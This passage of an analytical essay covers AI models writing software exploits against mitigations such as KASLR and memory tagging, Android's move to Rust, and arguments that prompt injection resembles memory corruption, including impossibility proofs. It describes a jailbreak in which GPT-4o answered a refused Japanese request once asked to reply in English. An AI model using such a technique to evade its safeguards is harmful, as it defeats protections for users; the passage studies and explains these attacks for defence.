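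The success rate in Lee and Brumley's test, 18 out of 41, is much higher than Mythos Preview's 17 out of 185 on V8 bugs in ExploitGym with mitigations on. But Lee and Brumley gave the model the patch that fixed each bug and chose bugs that experts knew or strongly suspected were exploitable. ExploitGym withheld the patches and included many bugs that may be impossible to exploit.

*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's account of these tests, puts the ExploitBench figure at 21 of 41 after adding runs in which the software prompted the model to keep going. Anthropic ran its own models, and the benchmark's developers then checked the results. Success meant control of the V8 process, which in a browser is comparable to control of one tab. To control the rest of the computer, an attacker would still have to escape the browser's process sandbox.

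### Friction and hard barriers

Based on Anthropic's April tests, Carlini and colleagues expect defences that rely on making exploitation "tedious, rather than impossible" to become considerably weaker, because a model running at large scale gets through tedious steps quickly. They expect hard barriers, such as KASLR and non-executable memory, to remain important, because even a patient attacker needs some further capability to get past them.

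One of the V8 bugs illustrates this kind of friction. Public exploits for it worked only some of the time. Seunghyun Lee, who co-created ExploitBench, had discussed a more reliable method with the person who wrote an earlier exploit, but they had dismissed it as too complex. Mythos Preview used that method, and its exploit worked almost every time. The method's complexity had protected users only while nobody was willing to do the extra work. A reliable exploit is also harder to notice because it causes fewer crashes.

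KASLR is harder to classify. It hinders an attacker who doesn't know any kernel addresses, but the Linux exploits in Anthropic's own tests got past it by using a second bug to leak one. The model also found a place where the kernel deliberately revealed one of its addresses to ordinary programs. If a few more hours of computing will usually turn up a leak, KASLR has become friction, because it only slows an attacker down, much as tedious work does.

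KASLR's strength as a barrier therefore depends on how scarce leaks are, which varies with the attacker's position. Leaks seem to have been plentiful for a user with an account on the machine. The failed remote attacks on Linux suggest that leaks are scarcer for remote attackers, although Carlini and colleagues credit the kernel's defences as a group and don't say which one stopped the model.

Non-executable memory stops injected code from running, but attackers can reuse existing code instead, as Mythos Preview did on FreeBSD. Against a skilled attacker, the defence mostly just adds extra work, and it is the kind of work that models do easily.

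So the distinction between hard barriers and friction describes single steps in an attack better than it describes whole defences. In the attack graph of Jacobs and colleagues, a hard barrier removes one edge. The attacker fails only if every other route also needs something they can't get. If any remaining route just takes a lot of work, the defence as a whole is friction.

It may be more useful to separate the work an attacker can do in private from the attempts they have to make on the real target. Models have made the private work easier, but they don't improve the odds of blindly guessing a secret on someone else's machine. Defences with enough randomness and few leaks should therefore remain useful, provided that someone notices the crashes from wrong guesses.

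### An exploit on memory-tagged hardware

Apple's Memory Integrity Enforcement, which uses memory tagging, faced an AI-assisted attack within a year of its announcement. In May 2026 the security company Calif announced what it called the first public exploit of kernel memory corruption on Apple's M5 chip with the protection on. *Memory Integrity Enforcement Exploit* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the company's description of the exploit, which used two bugs to go from an ordinary user account on a Mac to full control. It changed only data and did not redirect the kernel's code.

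Calif said that Mythos Preview helped find the bugs and assisted throughout the exploit's development. Calif's staff also played a large part. According to the company's timeline, quoted in Daring Fireball's *Aided by Mythos Preview, Researchers Announce MacOS Kernel Exploit* (2026), Bruce Dang found the bugs on 25 April and Dion Blazakis joined the company two days later. TechRadar's *This work is a glimpse of what is coming* reported that the work took five days. Nobody has said how long the same people would have needed without the model, so we can't tell from this case how much of the speed came from AI.

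The attack shows that a small team with a strong model could get past a defence that Apple designed to stop exactly this class of attack. Memory tagging may still have stopped many other attempts. The attack also began with code already running on the machine, so it is not the same as the remote phone exploits that spyware companies sell. A reply that Tsai also quotes calls Apple's system "a real improvement".

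### Replications and criticism

In their April 2026 essay *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, Bruce Schneier and David Lie complained that Anthropic had shown the public only a selection of its successes. Professional reviewers had agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 bug reports, but Anthropic had not said how often the model flagged correct code as vulnerable. If false alarms are common, experts still have to sort through them. Schneier and Lie also expected the model to do worse on unusual software, such as medical devices and industrial controllers, because its training data contained less of it.

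False alarms are a more serious problem for claims about finding bugs than for claims about exploiting them. A bug report may be wrong in ways that take an expert hours to discover, whereas an exploit either retrieves the secret file or doesn't. The distinction between finding and exploiting bugs also matters for replication. In Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models*, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both found the FreeBSD bug again, for less than $30 per file scanned. This shows that finding the bug did not require Mythos Preview, but not that the public models could have written the exploit unaided.

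Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), an independent review, also separated finding vulnerabilities from exploiting them. It combined about fifteen security benchmarks, most of them tests of exploitation, and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. The evidence on discovery was less clear. The model gave the maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily checked data-transfer program, one minor vulnerability and four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no sign that it was better than earlier tools. In June, Anthropic released Mythos 5, which it described as only modestly better than Mythos Preview at these tasks.

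Epoch AI's result on exploitation matters more for mitigations than the dispute over discovery does, because a model that is much better at exploiting bugs weakens these defences even if it finds no more bugs than before.

### Whether defenders get there first

Defenders can run the same models on their own code and fix the bugs they find. Carlini and colleagues expect this to favour defenders in the long run, as happened with fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of random inputs to make it crash. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people had feared, but large projects now routinely use them to find bugs before attackers do.

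Mozilla's Firefox 150 included fixes for 271 vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had identified, according to the blog NativeFirst. At 21 large organisations that Epoch AI followed, the number of serious vulnerabilities reported in May 2026 was 262% above the 2025 level. Part of that increase may come from spending, since Anthropic had provided up to $100 million in free use of its models. Earlier models might have found many of the same bugs with the same funding, but users benefit equally from the fixes either way.

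Fixing old bugs also hurts attackers who rely on secret ones. If defenders' models can find the kind of bug that stayed secret for years in the RAND data within months, an exploit will earn its owner much less, no matter how little it cost to write.

But a fix protects only the people who install it. When Carlini and colleagues published their report, developers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities that the model had found. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) explains that even a released patch puts unpatched machines at risk, because it shows attackers where the bug is. If an exploit now takes less than a day to write, an update installed within a week can arrive after the exploit.

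AI companies can also try to stop attackers from using their models by adding safeguards, which were removed by agreement for the ExploitGym tests. When Wang and colleagues turned OpenAI's standard filters back on for GPT-5.5, the filters blocked most attempts before the model did anything, and none of the rest made progress towards an exploit. Such filters give defenders some extra time, but they work only on models whose provider controls access. In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues expected models as capable as Mythos Preview to be widely available within six to twelve months.

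How much defenders gain from that time depends on the software. A browser maker can find a bug, fix it and send the update to most users automatically. The owner of an old router or factory controller may have no supplier left to write a patch, and then has to rely on the mitigations the device came with. Even a well-maintained C or C++ program gains new memory bugs as its developers add code, so they have to keep looking for them as long as they use those languages.

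## Memory-safe languages and the measured effect of removing the bugs

In C, the programmer has to make sure that every memory access is valid. In a memory-safe language, the compiler and runtime checks do this. Java has worked this way since the 1990s, but developers of operating systems and browsers mostly stayed with C and C++ because they needed speed and direct control of memory. Rust, first released in stable form in 2015, offers similar control, and Google has used it in Android long enough to measure the results.

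### How the language excludes the bug

*Safe Coding* (Kern, 2025) calls an expression like `a[i]` in C a risky operation, because it is safe only if the position `i` lies inside the array, and only the programmer's care ensures that. Care isn't always enough. In Kern's example, a C function adds two numbers to get a position in a 42-element array and checks that the sum is neither negative nor too large. If the first number is the largest an integer can hold and the second is 2, the sum usually wraps round to a negative number, which the check should catch. But the C standard leaves the result of the overflow undefined, so a compiler may assume that overflow never happens. Under that assumption, two non-negative numbers can't have a negative sum, so the widely used compiler gcc deleted the check and produced a program that always reads outside the array.

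In Java, Go and Rust, an array or list stores its length, and the program checks each position against that length before using it. If Portland State's students had attacked a Rust version of their exercise, the program would have stopped at the 65th byte, before anything beyond the buffer changed. Depending on the language, a failed check can end the program, return an error, or raise an exception that lets a server drop one malicious request and continue with the others. An attacker may still be able to crash the program this way, but can't redirect its execution. Kern describes the overhead of the checks as often negligible, partly because compilers remove those they can prove unnecessary.

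A length check doesn't stop a program from using freed memory, because the pointer may still fall within the original object's bounds. Java and Go prevent this with garbage collection. The running program regularly finds the memory it can still reach and frees only the rest, so no pointer can outlive the memory it refers to. *Cross-Language Attacks*, by Mergendahl, Burow and Okhravi, puts the overhead in Go at around 25% of processor time for some code. Collection can also delay a program's responses.

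Rust does most of this work before the program runs. Every value has exactly one owner, which is a variable, and the program frees the value when its owner goes out of use. Other code can borrow the value through a reference, but the compiler rejects any program in which a reference might outlive the value:

```rust
let message = String::from("hello");
let greeting = &message;     // borrow the string
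drop(message);               // free its memory
println!("{greeting}");      // use the reference
```

The equivalent mistake in C compiles, and the last line then reads freed memory. The Rust compiler stops at the third line with the error "cannot move out of `message` because it is borrowed". The programmer can fix this by swapping the last two lines.

A second rule, which covers subtler cases, is that a value can have either one reference that may change it or any number that may only read it at any moment. Suppose a program holds a reference to the first item in a list and then adds an item at the end. If the list has run out of room, the program moves the whole list to a larger block of memory and frees the old one, leaving the reference pointing to freed memory. Rust doesn't let the programmer add to the list while that reference is still in use.

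These rules also exclude some correct programs. In a doubly linked list, for example, each item has a neighbour on either side pointing to it, so two references must be able to change it. To write such a list or control hardware directly, a programmer has to use a block marked `unsafe`, where Rust allows raw pointers like those in C. Kern recommends enclosing this code in a small module that stays safe whatever input other code gives it. Experts then need to check only the module, and the compiler checks the rest.

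### Four generations of defence

Google's *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024) divides the industry's responses to memory-safety bugs into four generations:

1. Patching, in which developers fix bugs after somebody reports or exploits them.
2. Mitigation, which includes canaries and control-flow integrity.
3. Bug finding, in which developers search their own code, for instance with fuzzers. By October 2024, a free fuzzing service for open-source projects had helped people find and fix more than 8,800 vulnerabilities in 850 projects, according to Google (2024).
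4. Prevention, in which developers choose languages and libraries that make the mistake impossible or very difficult.

The order isn't strictly historical, since Java is older than StackGuard. Google's argument is mainly about the burden mitigations place on attackers and defenders. Mitigations are usually justified because they make attacks take more effort, but they also burden the defender every time the program runs, even when nobody attacks. They can slow the program, drain the battery and use more memory, so developers sometimes leave them out. Attackers eventually find a way round each mitigation, and the defender adds another. Meanwhile, better tools keep reducing the effort needed to write exploits.

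Google's example of such overhead is the part of Chromium, the open-source basis of Chrome, that draws QR codes. After developers rewrote it in Rust and removed its sandbox, it ran 20 times as fast. This is an extreme case, because drawing a QR code takes so little work that running it in a sandbox can easily take longer than the drawing itself. ASLR and canaries add much less overhead, so Google's argument applies much better to sandboxes and other heavy defences than to the mitigations that operating systems have shipped for twenty years.

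Teams also have to keep testing for bugs as the code changes, and they can never be sure that they are finished. Kern quotes the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence.

### Why changing only new code lowers the total

In 2013, Szekeres and colleagues called rewriting the world's C and C++ code unrealistic, and Google agrees. It plans to write new code in memory-safe languages and mostly leave the old code alone apart from fixing bugs. Google expects this to reduce the number of bugs, rather than only stop it from growing, because people gradually find and fix the vulnerabilities in old code.

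If a vulnerability lasts λ years on average and the decay is exponential, the share that remains after t years is:

```
remaining share = e^(-t/λ)
```

Google uses an average vulnerability lifetime of 2.5 years, based on Android and Chromium. After five years, e^(−2) or about 14% of the vulnerabilities remain, so new code has 7.4 times as many per line as five-year-old code. With the longer lifetimes that Alexopoulos and colleagues measured in open-source projects in 2022, the ratio is 3.4, which corresponds to an average lifetime of about four years.

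Suppose a team's new C++ code adds 100 vulnerabilities a year. With a 2.5-year lifetime, the number of undiscovered vulnerabilities settles at 250, with 100 discovered each year. If the team then writes all its new code in a language that adds none, the number of undiscovered vulnerabilities falls by a third every year. After five years, discoveries drop to about 14 a year, even though nobody has rewritten any old code.

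Google simulated a ten-year switch to memory-safe languages in a code base that doubles every six years. Vulnerabilities fell sharply by the end, even though the team was still adding some unsafe code and had more of it than at the start. The same calculation is an argument against rewriting old code first, because replacing a thousand lines of five-year-old C++ removes between a seventh and a third as many vulnerabilities as replacing a thousand new lines.

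However, these lifetimes come from vulnerabilities that somebody found, and people may search old code less. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD that let an attacker crash machines over a network. It also found a flaw in FFmpeg, a video library that people had fuzzed heavily for years, and the underlying mistake dated from 2003. The exploit developers in the RAND study also held bugs that stayed secret for years. Old code may therefore contain more vulnerabilities than the decay curve implies, and cheap searches by AI models could raise the number of reports for a while even if new code had no vulnerabilities.

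The FFmpeg case also partly supports Google's view. The 2003 mistake became a vulnerability only in 2010, when developers reorganised the code around it. Old code may have been changed recently, and the study by Alexopoulos and colleagues found most vulnerabilities in changes.

### The record on Android

Android's developers began to favour memory-safe languages for new code around 2019. ThreatDown reports 223 memory-safety vulnerabilities in that year and 85 in 2022, counting critical and high-severity bugs from Android's security bulletins. The number rose slightly in 2023, when people reported unusually many vulnerabilities of all kinds. Google projected 36 for all of 2024, based on 27 by September.

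Memory-safety bugs made up 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 and 24% in 2024. Vander Stoep (2025) reports in *Rust in Android* that the share fell below 20% for the first time in 2025. He published that figure in November but expected it to change little, because Android normally allows 90 days for a patch and most of the year's vulnerabilities were already known.

The fall from 223 to 36 is 84%, almost the 86% that the decay formula predicts after five years if developers stop adding memory bugs altogether. Android's developers had not stopped. Google's own programmers added much more C++ than Rust from 2020 to 2022, and about equal amounts of the two in 2024. New Java and Kotlin code may also have replaced some C++, but the fall still looks larger than the change of language alone would produce. Google also found the results better than its simulation had predicted, and suggested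 that its work on making the existing C and C++ safer might be the reason. The third generation of defences, including fuzzing, therefore probably caused some of the fall.

An industry-wide change is a less likely explanation. Google puts the normal share of memory-safety bugs elsewhere at 70%, and Microsoft reported in 2019 that its share had hardly changed in more than a decade.

The memory-safety share of vulnerabilities can also fall because other kinds become more common. If Google's counts and percentages cover the same set of vulnerabilities, Android had about 293 in 2019, 70 of them unrelated to memory safety, and about 150 in 2024, 114 of them unrelated. The total roughly halved, while the unrelated vulnerabilities rose by about 60%. That is close to how much the code would have grown if it doubled every six years, as in Google's simulation. So memory-safe languages don't seem to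 have done much to prevent mistakes such as a missing permission check, where the program accesses memory correctly but does the wrong thing.

Google argues that the benefit is greater than the halving suggests, because memory-safety bugs tend to be more severe than others, easier to reach remotely and more useful to attackers. Recorded attacks don't yet show a corresponding fall. Charrier and colleagues counted more zero-days in phone operating systems in 2025 than in 2024, although their figures include Apple's phones and longer exploit chains raise the count. Attackers need only a few good bugs, and they can look for them in parts of a phone that have little memory-safe code. The 2025 Android exploit chain went through graphics software and the Linux kernel, both still mostly written in C and C++. Android got its first production Rust driver with version 6.12 of the kernel, and Google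 is working with Arm and Collabora on a Rust graphics driver.

### Comparing Rust with C and C++

Vander Stoep also compared the rate of memory-safety vulnerabilities per line of code. Android contained about five million lines of Rust, in which developers had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability, which they fixed before release. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with Google's historical figure of about 1,000 per million for C and C++. Vander Stoep describes the reduction as more than a thousandfold.

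One bug is a very small sample, but the difference is large enough that this hardly matters. Even if the expected number of bugs were 5.6, roughly the highest value reasonably consistent with finding only one, Rust would have 1.1 vulnerabilities per million lines, about 900 times fewer than C and C++.

The age of the code is a more serious problem for the comparison, since much of Android's Rust is recent and people have had less time to search it. If vulnerabilities last 2.5 years on average before they are found, people would have found only a third of those in year-old code, and the true density would be three times the reported one. It could be higher still if researchers expect to find nothing in Rust and search elsewhere.

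Google also didn't assign languages to tasks at random. The C and C++ figure comes from years of work on all parts of the system, while developers chose where to introduce Rust. If they left the most error-prone tasks in C++, the comparison overstates Rust's benefit. But to explain the whole difference, those tasks would have to be hundreds of times as prone to memory bugs per line as the ones done in Rust, which seems implausible given that Rust's tasks include image decoding and firmware. The exact factor is unreliable, but Rust clearly prevents nearly all of the memory bugs that the same code would have had in C or C++.

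The evidence that development goes more smoothly in Rust than in C++ is more open to doubt because the differences are much smaller. Rust changes need about 20% fewer revisions than C++ changes of similar size and spend about 25% less time in review. Developers roll back medium and large Rust changes because of unexpected faults about a quarter as often as they do C++ changes. In 2024, Google reported that the Rust rollback rate was less than half that of C++.

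To make the comparison fairer, Vander Stoep grouped changes by size and counted only those by Android platform developers, many of whom work in both languages. He also found that Rust's rollback rate continued to fall over several years as more people adopted it, which suggests that its early results weren't due only to enthusiasts using it first. These checks still don't separate the effect of the language from the effect of the work it is used for. C++ changes often have to fit into old code that nobody fully understands, while Rust changes are more likely to belong to new, cleanly designed components. Comparing the same developers' work on new components in both languages would show how much of the difference comes from Rust.

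If even part of the difference is real, it is a reason to doubt that safer software has to cost more to make. Past security improvements often did raise the cost, and canaries and sandboxes don't make the programmer's work any easier.

### Unsafe blocks

The one vulnerability in Android's Rust code was in CrabbyAVIF, a library that decodes AVIF images. It was a buffer overflow in an unsafe block, with a severity score of 8.1 out of 10 (The Hacker News, 2025). Android's memory allocator, Scudo, would have made it impossible to exploit, because Scudo surrounds large blocks of memory with guard pages that the program cannot access. The overflow hit a guard page and caused a crash, which helped the developers find the bug. However, the crash reports did not clearly show that an overflow was the cause, which slowed the repair.

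Developers have found few vulnerabilities in Android's unsafe Rust, although some programmers have worried that unsafe Rust might be worse than C. About 4% of Android's five million lines of Rust, or around 200,000 lines, are inside unsafe blocks. If vulnerabilities occurred there at the same rate as in C and C++, those lines would contain about 200. Vander Stoep isn't sure why developers have found so few, but he suggests that most of Rust's checks still apply inside an unsafe block, that small modules make the code easier to reason about, and that reviewers look at it more carefully.

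Unsafe code still matters more to an attacker than its amount suggests, because programmers tend to need it in exposed places. Cloud companies use a virtual machine monitor to run several customers' systems on one computer and keep them apart. In April 2026, Carlini and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview had found a memory-corruption bug in a monitor that was written in a memory-safe language and already in use by customers. The bug was in an unsafe operation. A monitor can't avoid such operations because it has to give the hardware raw memory addresses. A malicious customer could use the bug to write out of bounds in the memory of the monitor's process on the host computer. This could easily crash the host, but the model did not manage to write a working exploit.

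Carlini and colleagues didn't name the program, because its developers had not yet fixed the bug, and Anthropic had not named it by July. It may have been Firecracker, a monitor that Amazon's cloud division AWS develops in Rust. On the day of Anthropic's announcement, AWS disclosed an out-of-bounds write in Firecracker (*CVE-2026-5747*, 2026), provided a fix and thanked Anthropic for reporting it. An attacker needed administrator rights inside their own virtual machine, and the bug affected only installations with an optional feature turned on. Running code on the host required further conditions, such as a customised kernel in the virtual machine. AWS said its own services were not affected.

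### When Rust and C share a program

Google and others are replacing C++ gradually, so most programs that use Rust also contain C or C++. Mergendahl and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that this mix can allow attacks that control-flow integrity (CFI) had blocked. A memory bug in the C part can overwrite a code pointer that the Rust part later calls without checking it. The attack works even if the C part has perfect CFI and the Rust part's only unsafe code is what it needs to call C. Both parts use the same memory, so nothing stops the write, and CFI doesn't detect the attack because every call and jump in the C part goes to an allowed place.

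Mergendahl and colleagues concluded that introducing a safe language gradually, without extreme care, "can indeed be detrimental to security". They analysed how often the conditions for such an attack occurred in Firefox, where developers had written some components in Rust, including those that calculate page styles and read MP4 metadata.

The warning applies to fewer programs than it might seem to. If the C part has no CFI, an attacker with a suitable bug can take over its control flow directly and gains nothing by going through Rust. Real CFI also has gaps, as Carlini, Barresi and colleagues showed with their attacks in 2015. Moving a component to Rust also removes its memory bugs, which leaves attackers fewer bugs to start from. Still, adding a small Rust component to a large, well-protected C program could make it weaker, because nearly all the old bugs remain and attackers gain a new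 way to use them.

Rust's developers can close much of the gap by adding the missing checks to the Rust part. Both languages' compilers must then describe function types in the same way, so that a check in one recognises a valid target in the other. A draft proposal, *improve-c-types-for-cross-language-cfi* (2022), set out how Rust could do this for C's types. Google later announced, in a post quoted on fedi.ml, that it had helped add these checks to the Rust compiler. It called the result the first fine-grained version for mixed programs that it knew of. The checks cover calls and jumps but not returns.

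*PKRU-safe* (2022) proposed separating the memory instead, so that the unsafe part of a program can't reach heap data belonging only to the safe part. This stops the attacker from overwriting the pointer in the first place, and can also protect ordinary data.

### Old code and the mitigations that protect it

*Secure by Design* (2024), a paper by Google's security engineers, says there is "no realistic path" to a version of C++ with strict memory-safety guarantees that include protection against the use of freed memory. The engineers were therefore considering a gradual move to other languages. Because there was so much existing C++ code, they also thought it necessary to improve it as far as practicable, with a safer subset of the language and memory tagging.

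Overflows are easier to deal with in old code. A post quoted in Slashdot's *What Happened After Google Retrofitted Memory Safety Onto Its C++ Codebase?* describes how Google switched its C++ programs to a version of the standard library that adds length checks to common data structures. Programmers don't have to rewrite the code that uses these structures, but raw pointers and freed memory remain dangerous. According to the same post, the move to memory-safe languages would probably take several years.

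For most old components, connecting new Rust to existing C++ is cheaper than a rewrite. Google gave the Rust Foundation $1 million in 2024 to improve how the two languages work together. A rewrite may be worthwhile where an attack would do the most damage. The company Edera used Rust to rewrite the management software for Xen, a system that runs virtual machines. Edera's *Rust or Bust* reports that the compiler caught design mistakes as well as memory bugs, but Edera sells the result, so its account is not neutral. A rewrite also discards years of small corrections, so it may bring back logic errors that developers had already fixed.

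During the move to memory-safe languages, mitigations protect the old C and C++ and the unsafe parts of the new code. For example, Scudo would have protected users from the CrabbyAVIF bug if it had reached them. But Android does not require Scudo, so some manufacturers' phones may lack it. Google expects to use mitigations more selectively as safe code replaces unsafe code, and Vander Stoep hopes to recover some of the speed lost to mitigations.

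Mitigations should also work better in a program with fewer memory bugs, partly because there are fewer leaks that defeat ASLR. Vander Stoep notes that attackers chain several vulnerabilities to get past defences, including those against memory corruption. If an attack needs one bug to leak an address and another to use it, and the number of each kind falls by 84%, the number of possible pairs falls by about 97%. The gain is smaller when one bug can do both, as it often can.

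US government agencies also advocate preventing memory-safety bugs. In a report that Google quotes, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) argues that only secure design can "break the vicious cycle of constantly creating and applying fixes". According to Edera, a later report by CISA and the National Security Agency cites the fall in memory-safety bugs' share of Android vulnerabilities from 76% to 24% after Android's developers prioritized Rust and Java for new code. The agencies' support adds authority but little independent evidence, since they rely on the same figures from Google.

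Google (2025) has also joined academic and industry partners in calling for a common standard for memory safety. A standard would help buyers, who can't easily tell whether a supplier has removed a class of bugs or only made those bugs harder to exploit.

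## The argument that prompt injection resembles memory corruption

Telephone exchanges once took control signals over the same line as callers' voices, so a caller could give the network commands by whistling the right tone. Telephone companies stopped this in the 1980s by moving control signals to a separate channel. *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2024) groups the whistling attack with buffer overflows and prompt injection, because in each case an attacker sends data that the system treats as a command. Austria's computer emergency team, CERT.at (2025), draws a similar parallel with computer memory, which stores bits regardless of how the processor will interpret them.

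Two papers turn this resemblance into an argument about how well defences can work.

### Two versions of the comparison

*Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Oberman and colleagues, 2025) compares a language model, which receives the developer's instructions and the user's input as one string, to a computer that keeps code and data in the same memory. In both cases the attacker can write any valid input. The paper concludes that defenders can't win an arms race under these conditions and should change them, as programmers do when they move to a memory-safe language.

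They separately compare safety fine-tuning, the later round of training that teaches a model what to refuse, to the security that engineers have tried to add to internet routing. Routing began as a system where network operators believed each other's announcements, and security added afterward tends to leave gaps. In one example, GPT-4o refused to say which tools would break a car when they asked in Japanese, but answered when they added, still in Japanese, that it should reply in English. They suspect that the safety training had examples in each language but none that asked in one language for a reply in another.

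That is a jailbreak, in which the user is the attacker, whereas in a prompt injection a third party attacks the user. A model can resist a jailbreak by recognising a harmful request, but an injected request may look harmless, in which case the model has to consider where it came from. Evidence about training models to resist one kind of attack may therefore not apply to the other.

Williams-King and colleagues also write that no effective defence against memory corruption has ever withstood further scrutiny from attackers. Researchers have found ways around nearly every mitigation, but the claim leaves out how much harder mitigations make an attack. For every model in the ExploitGym tests, mitigations blocked most of the exploits that the model had written without them. The paper predicts that attackers will keep winning until defences become more principled, but that depends on whether winning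 means finding any way past a defence or getting past it most of the time.

The second paper is Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*. A language model first turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, and it uses the same table of embeddings for the developer's instructions and a stranger's email. Pant and colleagues liken this shared space to memory that holds both code and data, and they match the defences as follows:

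| Computer memory | Language model |
|---|---|
| Stack canaries and ASLR | Guardrail classifiers and perplexity filters |
| Non-executable memory | Separation of instructions and data in the model's architecture (proposed) |
| Memory-safe languages | A way of representing text that rules out the confusion (unsolved) |

A guardrail classifier is a separate model that looks for attacks in the input, and a perplexity filter blocks text that a language model finds very improbable, such as gibberish. The table doesn't include training, but elsewhere Pant and colleagues call training "behavioral patching over an architectural vulnerability", which suggests that its counterpart in memory corruption is fixing bugs one at a time.

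Neither paper says that trained resistance is like a canary, though the idea is a reasonable extension of both. A filter isn't a very close match for a canary either, because a changed canary means that something has overwritten memory, whereas a filter classifies text by its content and can flag innocent text by mistake.

### The impossibility result

Pant and colleagues set out to prove that no amount of training or filtering inside the shared space can prevent prompt injection perfectly. They begin with a property they call semantic-faithful control. Under this property, a model's decisions about whether to refuse, which tools to use, where to send a request and what to store in its memory may depend on the meaning of an untrusted text but not on its encoding. If a model refuses a request in plain English, it should also refuse the same request in base64, a standard way of writing data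 as letters and digits.

The proof has three parts:

1. The model can't always tell where a piece of text came from, because trusted and untrusted text can have the same representation inside it.
2. Untrusted text affects the model's decisions. To produce each token, the model combines information from everything in its context, including the email.
3. Training covers a finite number of examples, while the ways to rephrase or encode a message are practically endless. Correct behaviour on the examples doesn't guarantee correct behaviour on the rest.

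The error formula belongs to the first part. Suppose a judge sees one representation, which is equally likely to come from trusted or untrusted text, and has to say which. However clever the judge is, the error rate can't fall below

```
smallest possible error = 1/2 × (1 - TV)
```

TV is the total variation distance between the two kinds of text. It ranges from 0, when every representation is equally common in both kinds and the judge can only guess at random, to 1, when the two kinds have no representation in common and the judge can always be right.

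Pant and colleagues compared token frequencies in public collections of system prompts and in 50,000 user messages, using the vocabularies of three model families. The two distributions overlapped by 52% to 55%. The smallest possible error rate is half the overlap, so these measurements roughly imply that the best classifier would misidentify the source of a single token 26% to 27% of the time.

A whole email gives the judge much more evidence. With the same frequencies, an ideal judge of a 100-token passage would be wrong less than once in 100,000 times if the tokens were independent. Real tokens aren't independent, and an attacker can write text to resemble a developer's instructions. Pant and colleagues add a version of the formula in which the attacker chooses text to minimize TV. They expect the error rate to approach 50% as the attacker's budget grows, but say they haven't proved this.

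### What the proof leaves open

Pant and colleagues assume that the two kinds of text overlap in the model's deeper representations, which also reflect a token's position and surroundings. Their argument depends mainly on this assumption, because any overlap makes perfect sorting impossible by definition. To support it, they measured the distance between 300 system prompts and 300 user messages at five layers of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. The distance was largest at layer 8 and then shrank towards the output. But they used an average distance, and two groups can be fairly close on average without overlapping.

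Semantic-faithful control is also different from resistance to prompt injection. A model that forwards the invoices whenever an email tells it to, whether in English, French or base64, would have the property because it treats every encoding alike, but the attack would succeed every time. Prompt injection could also fail against a model that lacks the property, such as one that never obeys emails but refuses some harmless questions when they arrive in base64. Pant and colleagues call the property a minimal requirement for AI agents. They infer from its impossibility that perfect prevention of prompt injection is impossible too, but this doesn't follow without a further argument.

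The third part of the proof still holds despite this objection, because no finite set of training examples can guarantee that a model will ignore every possible injection. But that doesn't prove that a successful attack exists. Dijkstra made much the same point about testing programs. Programmers can sometimes go beyond testing and prove that a program obeys a rule, as the Rust compiler does for memory. Williams-King and colleagues note that the rules people care about for AI systems involve things like human intentions, which are hard to write down formally.

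Even a fully successful proof would show only that no defence can be perfect. If TV were 0.999998, the smallest possible error rate would be one in a million. An attacker could also guess a 56-bit canary at the first attempt, but that is too unlikely to worry about. Pant and colleagues say that their result doesn't make defences futile. In a small experiment, they tried five injection techniques on two open models, and neither model complied with any of them, although the wording and length of the answers changed.

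A low average error rate is less reassuring for a model than for a canary, though. An attacker who guesses one process's canary by luck gains nothing against the next process, which has a different canary. But if a model misjudges one email in a million, an attacker who finds that email can send it again.

*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) offers another impossibility result, for wrappers that rewrite a prompt before the model sees it. A wrapper that leaves all safe prompts unchanged and always turns similar prompts into similar outputs cannot remove every vulnerability. The theorem does not cover systems that simply reject suspicious prompts. Pant and colleagues likewise exclude systems in which a separate program decides which tools may run.

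### The comparison with SQL injection

Many web developers compare prompt injection with SQL injection, an attack on databases. Suppose a website inserts the name a visitor types into a database command, between two quotation marks. A visitor who types a quotation mark can end the name early and add a command, which the database then runs. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so the database handles the text only as a value, whatever it contains.

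In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C considers the comparison with SQL injection dangerous because it suggests that a similar fix must exist. A database handles commands and values differently, so a programmer can keep them separate. A language model only predicts the next token from all the text so far, so he thinks prompt injection may never have a complete fix.

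David C groups buffer overflows with SQL injection as problems that developers can solve at the root. His example is Arm's memory tagging, which he describes as labelling memory by purpose. The tags only show whether a pointer matches the memory it reaches, so non-executable memory would have been a better example. His reasoning is still a serious objection to comparing prompt injection with memory corruption. Processors have always treated instructions and numbers differently when using them, so engineers only had to make the processor check which memory it was allowed to run. A language model has no separate step for running instructions where engineers could add such a check.

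David C agrees with Pant and colleagues about how models work but draws a different lesson. Pant and colleagues expect a long engineering effort, like the three decades of work on memory corruption, to produce models that keep instructions and data apart. David C advises developers to assume that the model can be fooled, to limit what the surrounding system lets it do, and to avoid language models where the remaining risk is too high. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", after the security term for a privileged program that an outsider tricks into misusing its privileges.

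He also cites the history of SQL injection as a reason to hurry. Those attacks peaked around 2010, more than a decade after people first described them, because websites had come to rely on databases before most developers protected them. He fears the same will happen with applications built on language models.

### Differences that matter to an attacker

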